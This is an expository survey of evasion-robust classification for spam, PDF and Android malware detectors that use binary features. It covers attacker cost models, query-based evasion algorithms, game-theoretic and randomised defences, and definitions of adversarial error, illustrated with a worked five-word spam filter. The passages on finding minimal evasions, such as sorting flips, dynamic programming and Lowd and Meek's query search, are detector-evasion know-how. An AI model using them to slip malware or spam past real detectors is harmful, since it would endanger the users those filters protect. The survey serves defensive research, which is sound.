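# Evasion-robust classification with binary features: game models, conserved features and tests against real attacks

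## Binary features, detectors and attackers who flip bits

Evasion-robust classification is the study of detectors that keep working after attackers adapt to them. These detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort items into two groups, here malicious and benign. They include spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files and Android apps. Many describe each item by a list of yes/no properties. An attacker who wants a harmful item to pass changes some of those properties and tries again.

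Operators usually respond by retraining the classifier on fresh examples. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call this a weak solution because attackers adapt quickly and each retraining requires labeling many new items. The alternative is to anticipate the attacker's reaction when choosing the classifier, which researchers often model as a game. Li and Vorobeychik also found surprisingly few such methods for yes/no features. Much of the earlier work assumed continuous features, which an attacker can change slightly, using calculus to find the best direction. That doesn't work for a feature such as whether a word appears in a message, which has only two possible values.

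### From an item to a list of zeros and ones

A binary feature is 1 if an item has some property and 0 if it doesn't. Han, Mandujano and colleagues (2023), in *The Android Malware Handbook*, use the example of an API call, which is an app's request to a function that the operating system provides. The binary feature is 1 if the code contains at least one such call, whereas a count would record how many. An item's binary feature vector lists the values of all its features in a fixed order.

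In email filtering, a binary feature usually indicates whether a message contains a particular word. The filter's designer fixes a vocabulary and represents each message as a vector with one entry per word, ignoring word order and repetition.

A PDF file needs more preparation. It is a set of objects that refer to one another, roughly in a tree. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, describe a file by its structural paths, the chains of names that lead from the root of the tree to an object. The path /Pages/Count leads to the number of pages, and /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when the document opens. They found over 9 million distinct paths in 658,763 files and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Missing paths were informative too. For instance, malicious files often lack metadata because their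 makers keep them small.

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known scheme for Android apps. Their program reads an app's manifest (the file in which the app declares what it needs) and its disassembled code, without running it. It extracts eight sets of text strings, including requested permissions, suspicious API calls and network addresses. Each string seen in the collection becomes a feature, about 545,000 in all. An app that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers will have a 1 for the permission SEND_SMS and another for the phone's telephony hardware.

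Recording only whether a feature is present, rather than how often it occurs, seems to lose little accuracy in these domains. Šrndić and Laskov tried path counts, relative frequencies and bare presence, and chose presence because it detected slightly better. In email, *Support vector machines for spam categorization* (1999) reported that support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, did best with binary features. Binary features are also practical. Nearly all of an app's 545,000 entries are zero, so a program need only store and add up the ones, and Arp and colleagues could analyse an app on a phone in 10 seconds on average. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) still describes high-dimensional binary vectors as the dominant approach to detecting Android malware.

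### Scores, thresholds and errors

The simplest detector on such vectors is a linear classifier. It gives each feature a weight, adds the weights of the features that are present to a constant called the bias, and flags the item if the resulting score reaches a threshold. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the feature vector, w the list of weights and b the bias.

Take a spam filter with five features, the words "free", "prize", "link", "meeting" and "invoice", in that order. Their weights are +2, +1, +3, −2 and −1, the bias is −2, and the filter flags a message when the score is 0 or more. A message with the first three words and neither of the others has the vector (1,1,1,0,0) and scores 2 + 1 + 3 − 2 = 4. The filter flags it. Now let the spammer change one entry, by deleting a word or adding one:

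| Single change | New score |
|---|---|
| Delete "free" | 2 |
| Delete "prize" | 3 |
| Delete "link" | 1 |
| Add "meeting" | 2 |
| Add "invoice" | 3 |

Each flip changes the score by exactly that feature's weight, whatever the rest of the message contains. Deleting "link" helps the spammer most, but no single flip gets this message through. Nonlinear classifiers, such as the one Šrndić and Laskov preferred, are harder to reason about because the effect of a flip depends on the values of the other features.

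The weights come from training. Each example has a label y, which is +1 if the example is malicious and −1 if it is benign. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), is a common measure of how badly the classifier treats an example. It is zero when the score is on the correct side of 0 by at least 1, and it grows linearly as the score moves the wrong way from there. The spam message above scores 4 and has no loss. A harmless note from a colleague that contains only the word "link" scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the filter wrongly flags it, and its hinge loss is 2.

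Training adjusts the weights to make the total loss small. It normally adds a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, to keep the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik minimise the sum of the losses plus δ times a measure of the size of w, where δ sets the strength of the penalty. If that measure is the sum of the absolute values of the weights (9 in the example), training tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the classifier.

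The colleague's note is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that the detector flags, and the detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of malicious items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. Arp and colleagues report one point on their curve, where the detector catches 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, or one false alarm for every 100 harmless apps installed. They considered that acceptable for a phone with a few dozen apps. The PDF detector made far fewer errors in its standard laboratory test, where Šrndić and Laskov counted 10 false alarms among 90,834 benign files and 44 misses among 38,207 malicious ones.

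The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole plot in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. But two detectors can have nearly the same AUC and still differ a good deal at the very low false positive rates where operators run them. All of these figures also describe items that nobody has altered in response to the detector.

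### What attackers control and what they know

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on such systems by the stage at which they happen. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training, for example by inserting examples into the training data or changing their labels. In evasion, the attacker changes only the items that the trained classifier has to judge. A spammer can poison a filter by planting an odd word in early spam, so that the filter learns to rely on it, and then leaving the word out of later messages. Deleting "link" from a message to get it past the trained filter is evasion. The same message can serve both attacks if the detector learns from its own recent traffic, but evasion is a hard problem even without poisoning.

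Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the classifier, including its weights and scores, and in the example would target "link" immediately. A black-box attacker can only submit items and see the response. McFadden and colleagues reserve the term "black-box" for attackers who see only the verdict, while Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, also apply it to an attack tool that receives the numerical score. With the five-word filter, a spammer who submits the original message and the five variants in the table will know every weight exactly if the filter returns scores, but will see only "spam" six times if it returns verdicts.

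Defenders often assume a white-box attacker when they test their own systems, because they already have white-box access and because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once attackers learn the secret.

The Hamming distance between two binary vectors is the number of positions in which they differ, so every row of the table is at distance 1 from the original message. A flip budget is the largest distance, or more generally the largest total penalty for changes, that the attacker will accept. In one of Li and Vorobeychik's models, the attacker looks for the lowest-penalty change that gets past the classifier and sends the original item unchanged if that penalty exceeds the budget. The budget reflects the assumption that the attacker wanted to send the original and loses something with every change to it.

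### Vectors and working files

An attacker can easily delete a word from an email, but may be unable to flip an entry in the feature vector of a PDF file or an app. Much of the disagreement over defences stems from this difference.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalises the difference between feature-space attacks and realisable attacks, which it calls problem-space attacks. A feature mapping φ turns an object z, such as an app, into a vector x = φ(z). A feature-space attack edits x directly and stops when the classifier accepts the result. In a problem-space attack, the attacker applies a transformation T to z, and the detector then computes φ(T(z)). The mapping generally has no inverse, because many apps can share one vector and many vectors correspond to no app.

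In Drebin, for example, a feature-space attack could set the telephony hardware feature to 0 and leave the SMS permission at 1. No real app has that combination because, according to Arp and colleagues, an app that requests permission to use SMS functions automatically gets an entry for telephony hardware in its manifest. Removing features is generally much harder than adding them. Šrndić and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows exactly which paths reveal that a PDF is malicious still can't simply remove them, since the malicious function may depend on them. Adding one feature may also add others.

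A change to a real object must therefore meet conditions that a vector does not record, and Pierazzi and colleagues list four. The attacker must have a way to make the change, and the altered object must still do what it did before. It should look plausible to a person who inspects it. It should also survive routine processing that doesn't involve machine learning. An attacker might add a permission to an app's manifest without using it, and a simple check for unused permissions would remove it.

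The flip budget can also mislead in the other direction, by excluding changes that are easy to make. It makes sense for images, where a small change keeps the picture recognisable. Tong and colleagues observe that inserting many do-nothing instructions into software moves it far in feature space but leaves its malicious function intact, while removing a single JavaScript tag can break the attack. Similarly, padding a spam message with a page of ordinary office prose takes almost no effort, but a budget of three flips would rule it out.

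So a feature-space model can give the attacker too much freedom in some ways and too little in others. A classifier trained against unrealistic attacks may still resist real ones, and most methods for building robust classifiers rely on this possibility because vectors are far easier to handle mathematically than files. One proposed fix still uses vectors but doesn't let the attacker change conserved features, which are features that can't be changed alone without destroying the malicious function.

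### Measuring robustness

Two measures are common. Evasion robustness is the share of malicious test items for which the attack fails, and attack success rate is the share for which it succeeds. Tong and colleagues compute evasion robustness on 100 malicious PDF files, so 0% means that all 100 files evaded detection.

The two measures add up to 100% only if they refer to the same items. McFadden and colleagues count successes within 20 queries, and only on malware that every classifier in the comparison had detected before any tampering. This is a fair way to compare attacks, but it leaves out malware that evades detection without an attack. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious apps and an attack then gets 45 of those 90 through. The success rate on detected malware is 50%, but 55 of the 100 apps go undetected. The omission can be large. In their main data set, the misclassification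 rate for malware from 2022 was 63.8%. Both measures also apply only to the particular attack tested, with its permitted changes and its limits on time and queries. A stronger attack may give a very different figure for the same detector.

Different kinds of evidence on defences support different conclusions. Mathematical theory can establish results, such as how few flips are enough to change a verdict, for every classifier and attacker that meet certain assumptions. It doesn't show whether a deployed detector meets those assumptions.

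Simulated attacks on vectors take little computation, so researchers can run thousands and compare many defences under identical conditions. However, a vector that evades the detector may not correspond to any working item. A failed attack also doesn't prove that evasion is impossible, because the search programs often return a good solution instead of the best one.

Experiments with working files avoid the first of these problems. If a modified PDF still carries out its attack in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) and the detector passes it, the detector can be evaded, regardless of what any model predicts. A failed attack shows only that this tool failed under these limits. The experiments are also slow and therefore small. With 100 test files, a different outcome on one file changes the measured evasion rate by one percentage point. Repeating the experiments on Android apps, network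 traffic and text can show whether a result depends on something specific to PDF files.

Proofs of robustness for a particular classifier come closest to a guarantee. They rule out every attack within a stated set of changes, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but do not cover anything outside that set. The table of single flips is a small proof of this kind. It covers all five possibilities, so no attacker limited to one flip can get that message past that filter. Checking every case soon becomes laborious, because with 6,087 features there are more than 18 million ways to flip two of them.

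## Theory: the contest between learner and attacker as a game

In mathematics, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Here the learner chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses how to alter each malicious item. Judging a classifier in advance requires predicting the attacker's best response to it, so the theory starts with the attacker.

### What the attacker wants

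Let x be the vector of the item that the attacker would like to send, x′ an altered version, and c(x′, x) the cost of the alteration. In the simplest case, the cost is the number of flips. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe an attacker who looks for the cheapest version that the classifier labels benign:

minimise c(x′, x) subject to f(x′) < 0

Li and Vorobeychik add the flip budget. If evasion would exceed this budget, the attacker sends x unchanged. They call the resulting model cost minimisation with budget constraint (CMBC).

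In the five-word filter, the message with "free", "prize" and "link" scores 4, and no single flip gets it below the threshold of 0. An attacker with a budget of one flip therefore sends the original, and the filter catches it. With a budget of two, only two of the ten possible pairs of flips get the score below 0. The attacker can delete "link" and "free", or delete "link" and add "meeting", and either pair lowers the score to −1.

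A CMBC attacker stops there, since a benign verdict is a benign verdict. Li and Vorobeychik's second model, balancing evasion cost and success (BECS), describes an attacker who also values looking more innocent than strictly necessary:

minimise min{0, f(x′)} + c(x′, x)

The first term is zero as long as the filter flags the message, so the spammer gains nothing by lowering the score without getting below the threshold. Below the threshold, each further point the score drops offsets one unit of cost. If a flip costs 0.5, the two-flip evasion gives −1 + 1 = 0, no better than doing nothing. Flipping all five entries gives −5 + 2.5 = −2.5, which is the best the spammer can do.

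That first term is awkward to optimise because it is flat wherever the filter flags the message, so a search that changes one word at a time finds no improvement until it crosses the threshold. Li and Vorobeychik therefore minimise f(x′) + c(x′, x) instead, and the attacker keeps the original if it already passes or if the solution is still flagged. They prove that whenever evasion is the attacker's true best choice, the relaxed problem also yields an evasion of equal value. However, it can also produce attacks that aren't worth making. At a cost of 1.5 per flip, the relaxed solution is to flip "free", "link" and "meeting" for a value of −3 + 4.5 = 1.5, although sending the original has the lower value of 0. A learner who uses the relaxation will therefore err towards preparing for too many attacks.

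### When the best attack is easy to find

When an attacker knows the weights of a linear classifier and every flip carries the same penalty, sorting finds the evasion with the fewest flips. The attacker ranks the flips by how much each lowers the score, then makes them in that order until the score is negative. This works because each flip has a fixed effect, so no set of k flips can lower the score more than the k most effective ones. In the example, the sorted reductions are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the first two are enough.

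Unequal costs spoil this. Suppose that deleting a sales word hurts the spammer more than adding an office word:

| Change | Reduction in score | Cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "invoice" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Add "meeting" | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Delete "link" | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Delete "free" | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Delete "prize" | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

The spammer needs a total reduction of at least 5. Choosing the changes with the most reduction per unit of cost first means adding both office words and deleting "link", for a cost of 13. "Invoice" then turns out to be unnecessary, and removing it lowers the cost to 12. But the cheapest solution adds both office words and deletes "free", for a cost of 11. The ranking misses this solution because "link" gives slightly more reduction per unit of cost than "free", but also more reduction than the spammer needs. This is the knapsack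 problem, in which whole items must be chosen to reach a target at the lowest cost. It is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, show that the NP-hardness of the attacker's problem gives the learner little protection. If the attacker rounds the effects of the flips to whole numbers, dynamic programming can go through the features one at a time and find the best combination of flips for each possible total effect. On their spam data, the attacker needed under 5 milliseconds per email when every added word cost the same, and about 500 milliseconds when longer words cost more.

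### Attackers who have to ask

Lowd and Meek's attacker doesn't know the classifier's weights, but starts with one flagged message and one that passes. The attacker can submit any other feature vector and sees only whether it is flagged. Lowd and Meek ask whether the attacker can find an evasion that changes the intended message little, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem.

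With continuous features, the attacker can change one feature until the verdict changes, infer the weights from where that happens, and then push the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost as far as necessary. This doesn't work with binary features, because each can only be flipped once. Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a given binary feature can ever affect a verdict. If a classifier has whole-number weights and flags an item when the weights of the features present add up to more than t, an added feature with weight ½ changes a verdict only if the other weights add up to exactly t. Deciding whether some subset of given numbers has a given sum is a classic NP-complete problem.

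An attacker does not need that knowledge. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from a message that the classifier accepts as benign, lists the features in which that message differs from the ideal spam, and tries to shorten the list. It undoes differences one at a time, as long as the message is still classified as benign. When it can undo no more, it tries to replace two differences with one new one.

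Suppose the spammer starts from an innocent message that contains only "meeting" and "invoice", which differs from the ideal spam in all five entries. The spammer puts back "free" and then "prize" without triggering the filter. Putting back "link" triggers it, and so does removing "meeting", but removing "invoice" doesn't. After five queries the spammer has a message with "free", "prize" and "meeting", which is one of the two evasions closest to the ideal spam, without learning any of the filter's weights.

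The algorithm doesn't always find the optimum, but it never ends with more than twice as many flips. To see why, ignore any flips that the current message shares with the best evasion. Suppose that the best evasion has m flips left, the current message has more than 2m, and either set of flips must lower the score by R in total. The most effective flip in the best evasion must then contribute at least R/m. Form m pairs from the flips in the current message, leaving at least one flip over. If every pair contributed at least R/m, the pairs would be enough and the algorithm would already have undone the leftover flip. So some pair contributes less than R/m, and the algorithm can still replace it with the best evasion's most effective flip. This proof assumes that every flip has the same cost, so it doesn't cover Li and Vorobeychik's restatement of the result for weighted costs.

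Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with nearly 290,000 binary features. The simulated spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words. In the median successful run, the spammer changed 23 words to pass a naive Bayes filter (which adds up how strongly each word suggests spam) and 10 to pass a maximum entropy filter. The number of changes was at most 50% above the minimum, much better than the guarantee. But the median number of queries was 261,000 for the first filter and 119,000 for the second. With a list of only 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. The attack also could not start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because the spammer found no first word that changed a verdict. An operator who limits test messages could therefore make this attack impractical, though Lowd and Meek designed it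 to be easy to analyze and say that domain knowledge can considerably reduce the queries needed.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extend the theory to a much wider family of classifiers, those for which either the flagged region or the benign region is convex (has no dents or holes). Their method finds evasions that change the attack almost as little as possible, without reconstructing the classifier, but it relies on real-valued features. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a learner can efficiently learn a type of classifier from data, an attacker who sees enough of the resulting classifier's verdicts can efficiently copy it. The attacker runs the same kind of learning algorithm on the verdicts, and the task is easier than the learner's because a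 classifier of the right type fits them perfectly. This result implies that secrecy is a weak defence for a detector when attackers can observe many of its verdicts.

### Searching without guarantees

Sorting fails for nonlinear classifiers, even when the attacker knows everything, because the effect of one flip depends on the others. Li and Vorobeychik use a general search called coordinate greedy, which picks a feature at random, changes it if that lowers f(x′) + c(x′, x), and repeats until the improvements stop. The only information it needs about the classifier is its scores.

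The search can also get stuck. For example, a filter might start at −3 and add 6 points if a message contains "free" or "prize" or both, while each deletion costs 1. A message with both words scores 3. Deleting one word leaves the score at 3 and adds a cost of 1, for a total of 4, so the search rejects that step. Deleting both would give a total of −3 + 2 = −1, but the search never gets there. A search that starts from a version with neither word stays there, because restoring either word raises the total to 4.

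Li and Vorobeychik therefore run the search from many random starting points and keep the best answer. Because there are finitely many vectors, enough restarts will find the optimum, though the number needed grows exponentially in the worst case. In their experiments, the chance of a suboptimal answer fell quickly after relatively few restarts. The quality of the search matters to the learner as well as the attacker, because a classifier trained against weak attacks may fail against an attacker with a better search.

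### Answering one predicted attack

Dalvi and colleagues were among the first to turn such predictions into a defence. In their game, the learner first trains a naive Bayes filter as if nobody will react to it. The attacker, who knows the filter completely, finds the lowest-cost disguise for each spam message and uses it if the cost is less than the value of getting the message delivered. The learner then adjusts the filter once, assuming the attacker has done exactly this.

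The reply changes how the filter interprets a message. An ordinary filter asks how likely a spammer is to write message x′. The new one asks how likely a spammer is to write any message whose best disguise is x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x with A(x) = x′

where A(x) is what the attacker sends in place of x. In the five-word example, "free, prize, meeting" looks innocent to the original filter. The new filter recognises it as one of the two cheapest disguises for "free, prize, link", adds in the probability of that spam, and weighs the total against the chance that a legitimate sender wrote the message.

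Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, with an attacker who could add at most 20 words to each message. Before tampering, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones. After tampering, it missed all 481 spam messages, while the filter designed to counter the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the redesigned filter missed 164.

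In these simulations, the learner knew the attacker's costs, gains and method exactly, and the attacker got only one turn. When Dalvi and colleagues let the contest continue in the word-adding scenario, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers add words that the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail, so the next filter stops treating them that way. Spammers then drop those words, and the following filter treats them as signs of legitimate mail again.

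The cycle's resting point is a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change. Dalvi and colleagues considered computing it directly to be generally intractable because there are too many possible classifiers. With only five binary features, there are 2³², or more than 4 billion, ways to sort the 32 possible messages into spam and legitimate mail. Later work made the problem manageable by restricting the classifiers, the attackers or both.

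### Preparing for the worst deletion

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) restrict the attacker to deleting features. The attacker can set up to K features of each item to 0, and the learner wants the classifier that does best against the most damaging deletions. They need no assumption about the attacker's motives, because they define the attacker as whoever causes the learner the greatest loss. Such a game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, is called zero-sum.

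The learner has to minimise a loss that contains a maximum over all possible deletions, but that maximum has a simple form. In the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), feature j contributes y·w_j·x_j to the product y·f(x). Deleting the feature removes its contribution. The worst deletion therefore removes the K largest contributions, and if s is their sum, the worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + s)

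In the spam message, "link", "free" and "prize" contribute 3, 2 and 1. With K = 1, s is 3 and the loss is max(0, 1 − 4 + 3) = 0. With K = 2, s is 5 and the loss is 2.

Training still looks difficult, because which K contributions are largest depends on the weights. Globerson and Roweis rewrite s as the smallest possible value of K·z + v₁ + … + v_d, where d is the number of features, no v_j is negative and z + v_j is at least as large as feature j's contribution. One can think of z as a cut-off and v_j as the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds it. With K = 2 and the cut-off at 2, only "link" exceeds it, by 1, and the total is 2·2 + 1 = 5 as before. The learner can now choose w, z and the v_j together in one minimisation. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

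The resulting classifiers avoid relying on a few strong features. In tests with only 50 training emails, they made fewer errors than a standard support vector machine on two spam collections. On one collection, taken from Globerson's or Roweis's own mailbox, the advantage lasted up to about 20 deleted features, after which neither classifier did better than always guessing the more common class. Globerson and Roweis gave the learner some help by choosing K using emails with the same number of deletions as the test emails.

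The model leaves out the easiest trick in spam, adding innocent words. In another respect it is too pessimistic, because it also allows features to be deleted from legitimate mail. A colleague's message with "link" and "meeting" scores −1 and passes. The worst deletion removes "meeting" and raises the score to 1, so the learner must guard against senders who make their own harmless email look like spam.

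### Opponents with goals of their own

Real attackers want to sell products or steal money, and any harm to the learner is a side effect. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that a fraudster's goal of making a profit isn't simply the opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam with very few false alarms. A learner that assumes attackers only want to hurt it gives up accuracy to stop attacks that no one would bother to make. Brückner and Scheffer instead give each side its own cost function, and the outcome then depends on who moves first.

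If both sides choose at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, identify conditions under which exactly one equilibrium exists and derive training methods that find it. According to Brückner and Scheffer, playing the equilibrium is safe only under further conditions. The attacker must also play it, because otherwise both sides may do arbitrarily badly. The equilibrium must be unique, because a filter from one equilibrium can do just as badly against an attack from another. The attacker must also know nothing about the chosen filter, a condition that fails as soon as spammers can send test messages.

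Brückner and Scheffer's own model is a Stackelberg game. The learner commits to weights w, and the attacker sees them and chooses a response that minimises the attacker's own costs. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the learner assumes the attacker will choose the one that is worst for the learner. The model drops the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the filter, but assumes that the attacker responds rationally.

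Their experiment compares several models of the opponent on real mail. They trained filters on 400 old messages at a time, represented as binary word vectors, and tested them on later messages in order of date, in 20 batches from each of four collections. The Stackelberg filter with their preferred attacker model (a logistic loss, which grows as a message looks more suspicious) was significantly better than a standard support vector machine in 69 batches and worse in 6. It was about even with the Nash filter, with 16 wins and 14 losses. A Stackelberg filter trained against the worst case beat the standard machine in 50 batches and lost in 8, but against the Nash filter it won only 2 and lost 57. Assuming a worst-case attacker was therefore better than ignoring the attacker, and assuming an attacker with separate goals was better still. The spammers behind these messages were reacting to the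 filters of their day and had never seen the ones in the experiment, so the results measure how well the filters coped with changing spam and could be different for a targeted attack.

Brückner and Scheffer can solve their game because the attacker's best response takes a simple form, shifting every vector by some multiple of w. Their method needs a feature space in which the attacker can reach every such point, and binary features do not provide one. In the five-word filter, shifting the spam message by −0.25 times the weights (2, 1, 3, −2, −1) turns (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25), with a score of −0.75. This vector passes the filter, but no message can produce it, because each word is either present or absent.

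### One attacker for each malicious item

Li and Vorobeychik keep the Stackelberg order of moves and use real binary vectors. They treat every malicious item in the training data as a separate attacker. The item reveals that attacker's preferences, in the sense that it is what the attacker would send if the classifier didn't interfere. Let O(w, x) be the best response of the attacker with ideal item x to a classifier with weights w, under CMBC, BECS or some other model. The adversarial risk is then

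Σ over benign items of loss(f(x), −1) + Σ over malicious items of loss(f(O(w, x)), +1) + δ‖w‖

where the last term is the usual penalty on large weights. Benign items stay as they are, because their senders aren't trying to evade anything.

Suppose the training set has just two items, the spam message and the colleague's harmless note that contains only "link", and the spammer will accept two flips. Under the original weights, the spammer's best response scores −1, for a hinge loss of 2. The note scores 1, which is also a loss of 2, and the absolute weights add up to 9, so the adversarial risk is 4 + 9δ. If the learner instead gives "free", "prize" and "link" a weight of 2 each, ignores the office words and sets the bias to −1, the spam message scores 5. Two flips lower that only to 1, so the spammer sends the original, which the filter catches with no loss. The note still scores 1, and the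 risk falls to 2 + 6δ.

No choice of weights can classify both messages correctly. The spammer can delete "free" and "prize", which leaves the same feature vector as the colleague's note, so the learner must either block the note or let the spam through.

This attacker causes a smaller loss than a zero-sum one. Under the original weights and with a budget of three flips, a CMBC spammer still stops at a score of −1, where the loss is 2. A zero-sum attacker would use the third flip to reach −3, where the loss is 4. The filter lets both messages through, so the second is no worse for recipients, but its hinge loss is twice as large. A learner who trains against the zero-sum attacker will therefore distort the classifier for no benefit.

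Old items may not reveal an attacker's real preferences. Spam collected while an earlier filter was running may already be a disguised version of something else, and the spammer may be willing to change it more than the model assumes. Minimising adversarial risk is hard because every change in the weights changes all the attackers' responses. Li and Vorobeychik solve small problems exactly with an integer program and large ones approximately by iterative retraining. They can also replace the flip count with a measure of change that doesn't count cross-substitutions.

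### Keeping the attacker guessing

All these learners commit to one classifier, which gives the attacker a fixed target. Suppose a spam message contains "free" and "link", and the spammer will delete one of these words. Filter A flags every message with "link", and filter B flags every message with "free". Each word appears in 2% of legitimate mail, and no legitimate message contains both. If the operator always uses A, the spammer deletes "link" and gets through. Always using B fails in the same way.

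Now let the operator use A with probability p and B otherwise, choosing independently for each message. A spammer who deletes "link" is caught with probability 1 − p, and one who deletes "free" with probability p. The spammer deletes whichever word gives the lower chance of being caught, so the operator's best choice is p = ½, and the filter catches half the spam even if the spammer knows p. The false positive rate remains 2%. A fixed filter that flagged either word would catch all of this spam, but it would block 4% of legitimate mail. Choosing at random is useful when blocking 4% is unacceptable, but a spammer who sends a million copies still delivers half a million.

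Vorobeychik and Li studied when a learner benefits from randomising between two classifiers. Suppose the classifiers have error rates ε₁ and ε₂, with the second at least as accurate, and disagree on a share Δ of items. If the learner uses the first with probability p, an attacker who tries to copy the mixture makes errors at the rate Δ·min(p, 1 − p). In their basic model the learner gives weight β to the attacker's errors and 1 − β to its own. As p rises from 0 to ½, the benefit from the attacker's errors grows at the rate βΔ, and the loss from the learner's own errors grows at the rate (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂). Both rates are constant, so the learner should either mix the two evenly or use only the second. In their experiments with spam filters, randomising made copying harder when the filters had little training data. With more data the two filters agreed more often, and the advantage faded.

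Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study the more general problem of which classifiers the learner should mix when it may use any classifier. Their attacker earns a reward that depends on the attack and incurs a fixed penalty if detected, while the learner is also penalised for false alarms. They prove that the learner must randomise, and that it needs only a small set of simple classifiers, each of which flags everything that would earn the attacker more than some threshold. The attacker imitates normal behaviour, but only among the most rewarding options.

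They also criticise zero-sum models as too pessimistic, yet they show that their own game has the same solutions as a certain zero-sum game. The attacker's actions do not affect the cost of false alarms, so adding that cost to the attacker's payoff does not change the attacker's best strategy. The excessive pessimism therefore comes from letting the attacker make changes that gain the attacker nothing, such as spoiling legitimate mail, rather than from worst-case reasoning itself.

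### When the learner is wrong about costs

Most of these models assume that the learner knows the attacker's penalty for each change. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side can usually make a rough guess. How much a bad guess matters depends on the model and on whether the guess is too high or too low.

Suppose first that the learner thinks attackers are more willing to adapt than they are. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer never sends the original message if disguising it is worth the effort. The formula therefore gives the undisguised "free, prize, link" a probability of zero as spam, and the filter lets it through. This reasoning helped to eliminate false alarms in their experiment, but a spammer who changes nothing would succeed. Adversarial risk doesn't have this flaw. Under CMBC, an attacker whose original item already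 passes will send it unchanged, so a classifier can't achieve a low loss on an item without flagging the unaltered version. Overestimating the attacker causes some false alarms for this learner, but it doesn't let the old spam back in.

Underestimating the attacker is dangerous in either model. With equal costs and a budget of one flip, the original five-word filter still catches the example message after any change the spammer can make. But if adding words costs the spammer nothing, adding "meeting" and "invoice" lowers the score from 4 to 1, and deleting "free" then lowers it to −1. The filter fails because the learner wrongly assumed that adding words has a cost, even though it had the right budget. The second set of weights, which ignores the office words, would have stopped this spammer.

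Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, model a game in which the learner faces one of several types of attacker, each with different gains and losses, and knows only how probable each type is. The learner's best strategy is again to choose randomly among threshold classifiers. The number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of possible vectors, so training is feasible even with many features. The learner can estimate the probabilities of the types from labeled data. In the basic model, though, a type that the learner hasn't listed, such as a spammer who loses nothing by padding messages, has no influence on the classifier.

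## Theory: how many bit flips suffice in principle

Game models predict what one kind of attacker will do to one classifier. Learning theory addresses more general questions about the set of all n-bit vectors: how many bit flips are enough against any classifier, and how many examples a learner needs to withstand them. The answers depend on what counts as an error after an attack.

### Three definitions of an adversarial error

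Let h(x) be the label the classifier assigns to a vector x, c(x) the true label, and x′ the altered vector. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish three definitions of a successful attack by what they compare h(x′) with. Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds if h(x′) differs from h(x). Under the corrupted-instance definition, h(x′) must differ from c(x), the true label of the original vector. Under the error-region definition, h(x′) must differ from c(x′), so the classifier must mislabel the altered vector.

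Suppose a message is harmful exactly when it contains "free" and "link", but the filter flags only messages that contain "free", "link" and "prize".

| Original message | Change | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize, link | Delete "link" | error | error | no error |
| free, prize, link | Delete "prize" | error | error | error |
| free, link | None | no error | error | error |
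| free, link | Add "prize" | error | no error | no error |

Deleting "link" makes the message harmless, so the filter is right to let it through, but two of the definitions count this as a success for the attacker. Adding "prize" to a message the filter had missed corrects the filter's mistake, but the prediction-change definition counts this as an error.

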